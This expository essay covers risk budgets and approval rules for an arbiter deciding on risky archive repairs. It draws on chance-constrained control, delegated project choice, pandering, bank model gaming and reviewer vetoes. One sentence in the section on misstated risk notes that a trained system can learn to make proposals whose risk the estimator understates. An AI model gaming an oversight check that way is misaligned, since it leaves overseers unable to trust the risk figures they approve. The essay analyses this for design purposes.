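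Engineers use the *union bound* to turn a limit on total risk into limits for each step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the allowances for all the steps add up to 0.01, the total risk is therefore at most 0.01, even if the failures are related. An owner could allow 0.001 for each of ten repairs, for example. The true total would be 0.00996 if the failures were independent, which is very close to the bound, but only 0.001 if all ten repairs would fail together. The bound is useless for large totals. A hundred risks of 0.01 add up to 1, and no probability can be higher than 1 anyway.

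Equal shares are rarely the best division. Suppose an owner has two archives, accepts a 0.014 chance of losing either, and has these choices.

| Archive | Gentle repair | Strong repair |
|---|---|---|
| First | benefit 30, risk 0.002 | benefit 60, risk 0.012 |
| Second | benefit 40, risk 0.002 | benefit 45, risk 0.012 |

If the permitted risk is 0.007 for each archive, only the gentle repairs are allowed, and the benefit is 70. Changing the limits to 0.012 for the first archive and 0.002 for the second raises the benefit to 100, while the total permitted risk stays at 0.014.

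Ono and Williams's method finds such divisions automatically. It starts with equal shares, calculates the best plan, and finds the steps where the plan leaves part of its share unused. It moves some of that unused risk to the steps where the limit constrains the plan, then recalculates. No round can make the plan worse. On 237 random problems with a total limit of 5%, the average objective value (lower is better) was 0.091, against 0.350 for an older method that kept much wider safety margins. The true chance of failure was 3.8% with the new method and below 0.001% with the old one, whose plans were therefore far safer than the limit required. The calculation assumes disturbances that follow a bell curve of known width. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on the union bound.

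Another method applies the same penalty per unit of risk at every step. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) limit the expected number of failures, which is never less than the probability of at least one. They then find the penalty, or shadow price, at which the best plan meets the limit. A shared penalty explains the uneven division above, since extra risk adds 3,000 units of benefit per unit of probability on the first archive and only 500 on the second.

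Harms of different severity can have separate risk budgets. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes passengers in a small automated aircraft who accept a 1% chance of missing a planned stop but only a 0.0001% chance of flying into a storm or a no-fly zone.

### When the budget runs out

A budget fails if the arbiter refills it each time it makes a new plan. Suppose the limit is 0.01 over a hundred steps, and the arbiter plans ten steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. If each ten-step plan is allowed a tenth of the total, 0.001, every plan may put all of that risk into its first step. The total could then reach 0.1, ten times the limit. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, prove that in general the total can reach the limit multiplied by the number of steps in each plan.

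Their remedy is to have the program track how much risk it may still take. After every action, it subtracts the risk it has just taken, including the risk of an emergency stop at the next step. It accepts a new plan only if the remaining allowance covers the risk of both the plan and a stop. If no plan qualifies, the vehicle stops at once, using the allowance already set aside for a stop. They tested the method in driving simulations and ran it on a self-driving truck.

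The truck can end in a safe state, because the researchers count a stationary vehicle as safe. An archive on failing disks has no such state, since waiting also uses up the risk budget. Its owner could reserve enough of the budget for one last operation, such as copying the data to new disks, and forbid any repair that would use that reserve. Otherwise, the arbiter will have to apply the owner's fallback rule once the budget runs out.

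### Who decides how long the budget lasts

Before the Mars rovers landed, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, and used the result to decide whether to correct course, as Ono, Pavone and colleagues recount. It was clear what each limit covered because a landing ends within minutes. An archive has no natural end, so a limit of 0.01 on the chance of losing it could apply to a week, a year or its whole life. Even if the limit applies to each year, it allows a 39% chance of loss over fifty years.

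Huang and colleagues write the permitted total as ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed amount, δ is an extra allowance per step and T is the number of steps. A single task can have a fixed amount and no extra allowance. For a system that runs indefinitely, a steady allowance limits the rate of harm, but the permitted total grows without end. The owner could instead halve the allowance every year, starting at 0.005, and the sum would never exceed 0.01. But by the tenth year the allowance would be about one in 100,000, so whoever was in charge could approve almost nothing.

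Neither schedule is right for every owner, but the arbiter should not choose between them, because an arbiter who can start a new period whenever the balance is low has no limit. Even with fixed dates, an arbiter with risk left over in December has a reason to use it before the balance resets. An owner who wants the archive to last thirty years should set a thirty-year total and decide how much of it to leave for later managers. A shared total also removes most of the advantage of splitting one risky repair into several smaller ones.

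### Why a limit on total damage does not split into steps

The union bound works well for harm that either happens or doesn't, but is less useful when damage accumulates. Suppose the owners can rebuild up to 100 records from paper, and each of two repairs has a 0.1 chance of destroying 60 records. Neither repair alone can destroy more than 100, so each passes any limit on the probability of doing so. Together they might destroy 120, with probability 0.01 if the failures are independent, 0.1 if the same fault causes both, and zero if the fault can occur only once.

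Kim and Jang's two coin-toss treatment plans have the same figures at every stage, but one exceeds a budget of one treatment with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/4. No formula that uses only the figures for each stage can be right in general, because it would give both plans the same answer.

The owners could still allow each repair to destroy at most 50 records, which would guarantee that no more than 100 are lost in total. That limit would rule out both repairs above, even if the fault could occur only once.

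### Plans that later look wrong

A limit on the chance of a large loss can also make an arbiter change its plan halfway through. Suppose the owners accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than 100 records over two repairs. The first repair is unavoidable and has a 10% chance of destroying 80 records. For the second, the arbiter can choose a gentle repair, which has a benefit of 20 and destroys nothing, or a strong one, which has a benefit of 50 and a 40% chance of destroying 50 records.

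At the start, the best plan is to use the strong repair whatever happens. The total exceeds 100 only if both repairs go badly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, within the 5% limit. Suppose the first repair destroys 80 records. The strong repair now has a 0.4 chance of taking the total past 100, so an arbiter who applies the 5% limit again will switch to the gentle one, even though the original plan allowed for this loss and the owners' aims haven't changed.

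Keeping to the plan gives a benefit of 50, while switching after a bad first repair gives 47 on average and removes any chance of losing more than 100 records. Many owners would prefer to switch. Following the original plan can be especially reckless after a disaster, because if the first repair had destroyed 120 records, the limit would already be broken and further damage could not raise the probability of breaking it.

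The standard fix is to include the damage so far in the *state*, the description of the situation that the arbiter uses to choose an action. "Second repair, nothing lost" and "second repair, 80 records lost" become separate states with their own instructions. The arbiter can then find the best plan by working backwards from the last repair. Kim and Jang note that working backwards is otherwise impossible under a tail limit. The calculation is longer, because every stage now has as many states as there are possible damage totals. It also needs a model of how each action changes the state. Kim and Jang had no such model, so they scored each strategy as a whole.

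Recording the damage lets the arbiter calculate the plan, but to follow it, the arbiter must also carry forward the risk that the plan assigned to each state. Here that risk is 0.4 after a bad first repair and zero after a good one, for a probability-weighted average of 0.04. An arbiter that resets the limit to 0.05 at the second repair will still switch away from the plan.

Assigning a fixed value to staying within the limit avoids the conflict. If the owners value staying within 100 records at 100 units, the strong repair after a bad start is worth 50 − 40, or 10, and the gentle one is worth 20, so the arbiter would choose the gentle repair at that point. The arbiter would also have planned this from the start, because that plan is worth 47 and always using the strong repair is worth 46.

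### Ruin and the long run

A popular argument for expected value is that gains and losses average out, which is true for an owner with a thousand archives. Using repair B on all of them brings a benefit of 80,000 and destroys about thirty archives, for a net gain of about 50,000. The argument fails for an owner with one archive that needs a repair every week, because the first loss ends the series. If the owner uses B every week, the archive has about a 21% chance of surviving the year.

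This is a serious objection to multiplying one week's expected value by the number of weeks, but expected value can account for ruin. Suppose the same four repairs are on offer every week until the archive is lost, and the owner cares equally about benefits in every week. A repair with risk p, chosen every week, takes place 1/p times on average, including the time it destroys the archive, so its total expected value is b/p − 1,000.

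| Repair used every week | Expected value of one repair | Average number of repairs | Expected value of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12.5 | 250 |
| B | 50 | 33 | 1,667 |
| C | 48 | 83 | 4,000 |
| D | 28 | 500 | 14,000 |

B is the best repair to make once, but D is by far the best to repeat. An owner who loses the archive loses its own value of 1,000 and also the future repairs, worth another 14,000. Counting the full loss of 15,000, D beats B by 370 units in any given week, whereas counting only the archive's own value, D trails B by 22. The owner doesn't need to add a separate aversion to ruin if the loss already includes everything the ruin would end.

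But this price depends on how long the system will run and what repairs it will need. If the owner will close the system after the next repair, 1,000 is the right figure and B is the right choice. An arbiter who doesn't know the system's future can only guess the price, and the owner may find it easier to state a limit on the total risk.

If benefits have a ceiling, as in Lee-Stronach's approach, assigning a finite negative utility to a harm can have the same effect as limiting its total risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000 and the benefits of saving lives never exceed 100, so a single act may carry up to a 10% risk. If the cap of 100 covers everything a person does over a lifetime, the expected number of such killings in any series of acts worth doing is also at most 0.1. If the cap applies to each act separately,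 that number can grow without limit.

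## When those who make the proposals know the rule

So far we have assumed that the engineers' figures could be wrong, but that nobody had chosen them to win approval. An engineer who earns money from a repair wants the arbiter to approve it, and one who knows the arbiter's rule knows which figures affect the decision. Engineers can also influence the choice without stating anything false, because they decide which repairs to propose.

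### Refusing a good proposal to get a better one

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a proposer who picks a project from a private list. The arbiter can check the proposed project but cannot see the others. In the basic model, the arbiter also cannot pay for better proposals and can only announce in advance which projects it will accept.

Suppose one contractor looks after the archive and earns 9 from repair A and 7 from repair B. Repair A is always possible, while B is possible 60% of the time, and only the contractor knows when. The expected values of A and B to the owner are still 20 and 50.

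| Announced rule | What the contractor proposes | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything better than waiting | A | 20 |
| Accept only B | B if possible, otherwise nothing | 30 |
| Always accept B, and accept A three times in four | B if possible, otherwise A | 36 |

Refusing A means losing a worthwhile repair 40% of the time, but it makes the contractor offer B whenever B is possible. The last rule adapts an idea from *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*. It works because offering A gives the contractor a three-in-four chance of earning 9, which is worth 6.75 on average, slightly less than the certain 7 from offering B.

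Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the arbiter should refuse some that are better than nothing. The arbiter loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worth having, and the refusal sometimes leads the proposer to offer a clearly worthwhile one. The standard should be strictest for the projects that benefit the proposer most. In their 2008 working paper, they apply this to mergers. A regulator who cares equally about firms and consumers may do better by approving only mergers that don't hurt consumers, because firms already look for the most profitable merger available to them.

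This gives the arbiter a reason to use a stricter rule than expected value even if every estimate is exact. But the arbiter has to keep to the rule. When the contractor proposes A because B is impossible, accepting A would gain 20 and refusing it would gain nothing. A contractor who expects the arbiter to give in will propose A every time.

The threat to refuse also depends on the default being tolerable. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) points out that if the arbiter had to choose one of the proposals offered, the proposer would offer only their own favourite. If waiting had a 0.03 chance of losing the archive, it would be worth −30, and accepting only B would average 18, which is worse than accepting whatever is proposed. Accepting A three times in four would still average 33.

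A strict rule has another drawback when proposers must work to find projects, because they search less if the arbiter is likely to refuse what they find. In that version of the model, the best rule can permit some projects that are worse than doing nothing, to keep proposers searching. Permitting such projects is hard to defend when the harm is permanent.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove that the right simple threshold on value secures at least half the expected value the arbiter would get by examining all the candidates directly, however far apart the two sides' interests are. To set the threshold, the arbiter has to know how many candidates the proposer examines and how their values are distributed, but not what the proposer gains from each.

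Competition among proposers can help further. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews models in which several proposers each put forward a project and only the winner gains anything. If the proposers have similar lists of projects, the arbiter's result gets closer to what it would achieve by searching for itself as the number of proposers grows. Most of these results require the arbiter to verify the value of what it receives, and although an arbiter can verify that a repair restores the service, it cannot verify that the repair's risk is 0.002.

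### Recommending whatever looks best

An adviser can distort a recommendation even when the adviser and the arbiter agree on which project is better. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an adviser who shares the arbiter's interests, except that the adviser gains nothing if the arbiter chooses the default.

In their example, project one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and project two is worth 4 or 6. Only the adviser knows the actual values. Suppose the default is worth 5.2 to the arbiter. An honest adviser would recommend project one when it was worth 7 and project two otherwise. Project two would then be worth 5 on average when recommended, so the arbiter would accept project one and refuse project two. The adviser would therefore do better to recommend project one even when it was worth 1, since recommending project two would get the adviser nothing.

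Che and colleagues call this *pandering* and calculate its equilibrium. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, the adviser recommends project one, the worse project, a third of the time. The adviser therefore recommends project two more often when it is worth 6 than when it is worth 4, which raises its average value when recommended to 5.2. The arbiter accepts project two one time in four when it is recommended, and always accepts project one.

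The arbiter gets 5.75 on average, but would get 6 if the default were worth 5 or less and the adviser had no reason to pander. The better default therefore makes the arbiter worse off. Once the default is worth more than 5.5, the arbiter ignores all advice. The adviser panders toward project one, even though its average value is 4 and the other project's is 5, because project one looks better once someone has recommended it.

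Committing to a rule in advance reduces pandering but doesn't eliminate it. When advice involves pandering, letting the adviser decide works better than listening to the advice, and in this example it brings the average back to 6. The archive's owners could safely let the engineer decide only if the engineer minded losing the archive as much as they do. Checking the recommended project's value would solve the problem completely, since the two sides disagree only about the default.

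### What each rule encourages

An engineer willing to misstate a figure will choose the one that changes the score most. For repairs with a risk below 0.05, the table shows how much an engineer would have to overstate the benefit to gain as much as by understating the risk by 0.001.

| Rule | Equivalent false benefit |
|---|---|
| Benefit alone | 0 |
| Expected value | 1 |
| Variance penalty at 0.001, or Buchak with squared probabilities | about 2 |
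| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 |
| Veto or limit on risk | 0, unless the repair then passes |

Under value-based selection, an engineer can improve a proposal's chances by exaggerating its benefit. The owners can catch this lie fairly easily, because they will soon see whether the service is back. The more cautious rules, risk-adjusted scores and limits, give engineers more reason to understate the risk. That lie is harder to catch, because after one year without an incident the owners can hardly tell whether the risk was 0.002 or 0.012.

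German banks provide good evidence of this. From 2007, regulators let large banks use their own estimates of default risk to determine how much capital they had to hold. Because regulators approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the requirement. The banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the real risk. Underreporting was greater at banks that were short of capital.

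The banks hardly changed their estimates for existing borrowers when those borrowers' loans moved to the new system. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, but they accept that other explanations are possible.

A risk estimate can be too low without anyone lying. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, note that traders often know where an estimate is wrong and can choose portfolios whose risk it understates. They also found that the estimates were too low when traders didn't know about the errors but built their portfolios using the same estimated figures. Similarly, a system trained to get its proposals past a risk estimator can learn to make proposals whose risk the estimator understates,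 even if nothing in the system represents the estimates as wrong.

### Splitting a proposal

A fixed veto also encourages engineers to divide their work. Suppose a repair has a 0.044 chance of destroying the archive, and the limit is 0.01. Its engineer submits it as five smaller jobs, accurately stating the risk of each as 0.009. Every job passes, but the chance that at least one destroys the archive is still 1 − 0.991⁵, or 0.044.

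Under expected value, an engineer gains almost nothing by splitting a repair. A whole repair with a benefit of 60 has an expected value of about 16, and the five jobs it splits into have an expected value of 3 each. Expected value is instead vulnerable to bundling, because an engineer can attach unnecessary work to a good repair. B would still beat waiting if its engineer added an extra that was profitable for the engineer but reduced the owner's expected value by 20.

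The arbiter can stop engineers from splitting a risky job into smaller ones by judging linked jobs as one proposal, but someone then has to decide which jobs are linked. Jobs that serve the same purpose are an obvious case, but an engineer can disguise the link by submitting them months apart or through colleagues. If the arbiter links everything that touches the same disks, routine maintenance may be rejected because of an unrelated repair. A total risk allowance for the archive avoids the question of what is linked, but it gives engineers a reason to submit early, before others use it up.

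### Independent checks and penalties

The most direct remedy for understated risk is to get the estimate from someone who gains nothing from approval. The cost depends on how many proposals need checking. Suppose there are a hundred possible repairs, one worth 80 and the rest worth nothing, and each inspection costs 2. An arbiter working alone would need about 50 inspections, costing about 100, to find the good one. If an engineer who earns nothing from a refusal names a repair and the arbiter inspects only that one, the owner gains 78.

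*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement when proposers may lie about value. It proves that an arbiter who only inspects, or who only asks for one proposal and inspects it, can get an arbitrarily small share of the best achievable result. If asking is free, choosing whichever of the two approaches has the higher expected value always secures at least a third of that result.

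These inspections reveal a project's exact value, but inspecting the disks cannot reveal the exact size of a small risk. An independent checker would still need records of hundreds of comparable repairs, from someone other than the proposer, to confirm that a risk is below 0.01.

The owners could instead penalise engineers whose repairs destroy an archive. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an engineer whose repair has a true risk of 0.012. The engineer would prefer refusal only if the penalty exceeded 10 divided by 0.012, or about 833. If the true risk were 0.002, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000. Few engineers could pay that much, and raising a fine beyond what someone can pay does little to deter them. An honest engineer who proposes D would also face the 833 penalty 0.2% of the time, and might prefer to propose nothing.

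Penalties for inaccurate estimates can also discourage better ones. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that banks that had underreported more risk were less likely to report switching to a model that implied higher capital requirements.

### Several reviewers, each with a veto

Owners who distrust proposers often add reviewers. Suppose each of five reviewers wrongly refuses 10% of good proposals and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. All five will then approve a good proposal only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

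| Approvals needed out of five | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a rule for choosing among these. The arbiter should require the fewest approvals for which proposals with exactly that many are worth accepting on average. Suppose half the proposals are good and gain 60, and the other half are certain to lose 1,000. With three approvals and two refusals, a proposal is nine times as likely to be good as bad, which isn't enough because the loss is about 17 times the gain. With four approvals and one refusal, it is 729 times as likely to be good, which is enough. Giving every reviewer a veto would be right only if the loss were more than 729 times the gain, or about 44,000.

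Sah also warns that reviewers find unfamiliar projects harder to judge and may be especially likely to reject good ones. When copying technology became feasible, almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for it, and Xerox was the exception. If each department in a company has a veto, very few new ideas may get through, and inventors may stop producing them.

The opposite arrangement lets any one party act without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many actions even if everyone wants only the common good. The more people who are able to take a harmful action, the greater the chance that at least one of them mistakes it for a good one. If the action is worse than doing nothing by one standard deviation of the estimation error, that chance is about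 50% with four people. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same, and the rabbits became a major pest.

Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. In both cases they suggest that people ask what they would think if their own view settled the outcome. Someone able to act alone should suppose that everyone else has chosen not to act, and someone with a veto should suppose that everyone else has approved. In their five-person model, a majority vote did nearly as well as knowing the true value. They concede that defying the majority sometimes seems to have been right, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers.

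The two errors have different consequences when harm is irreversible. An engineer can resubmit a repair that one reviewer wrongly refused, as long as the disks survive, but nobody can restore an archive that one engineer wrongly destroyed. This favours vetoes over unilateral action, although in the table, requiring four approvals out of five already stops nearly every bad proposal.

Engineers who know the rule may also try to get around the reviewers. If an engineer needs only one approval and can try all five reviewers in turn, a bad proposal gets through 41% of the time, even though each reviewer would stop it 90% of the time. The owners can prevent this by showing later reviewers every earlier refusal. A bad proposal is 729 times as likely as a good one to receive four refusals and one approval.
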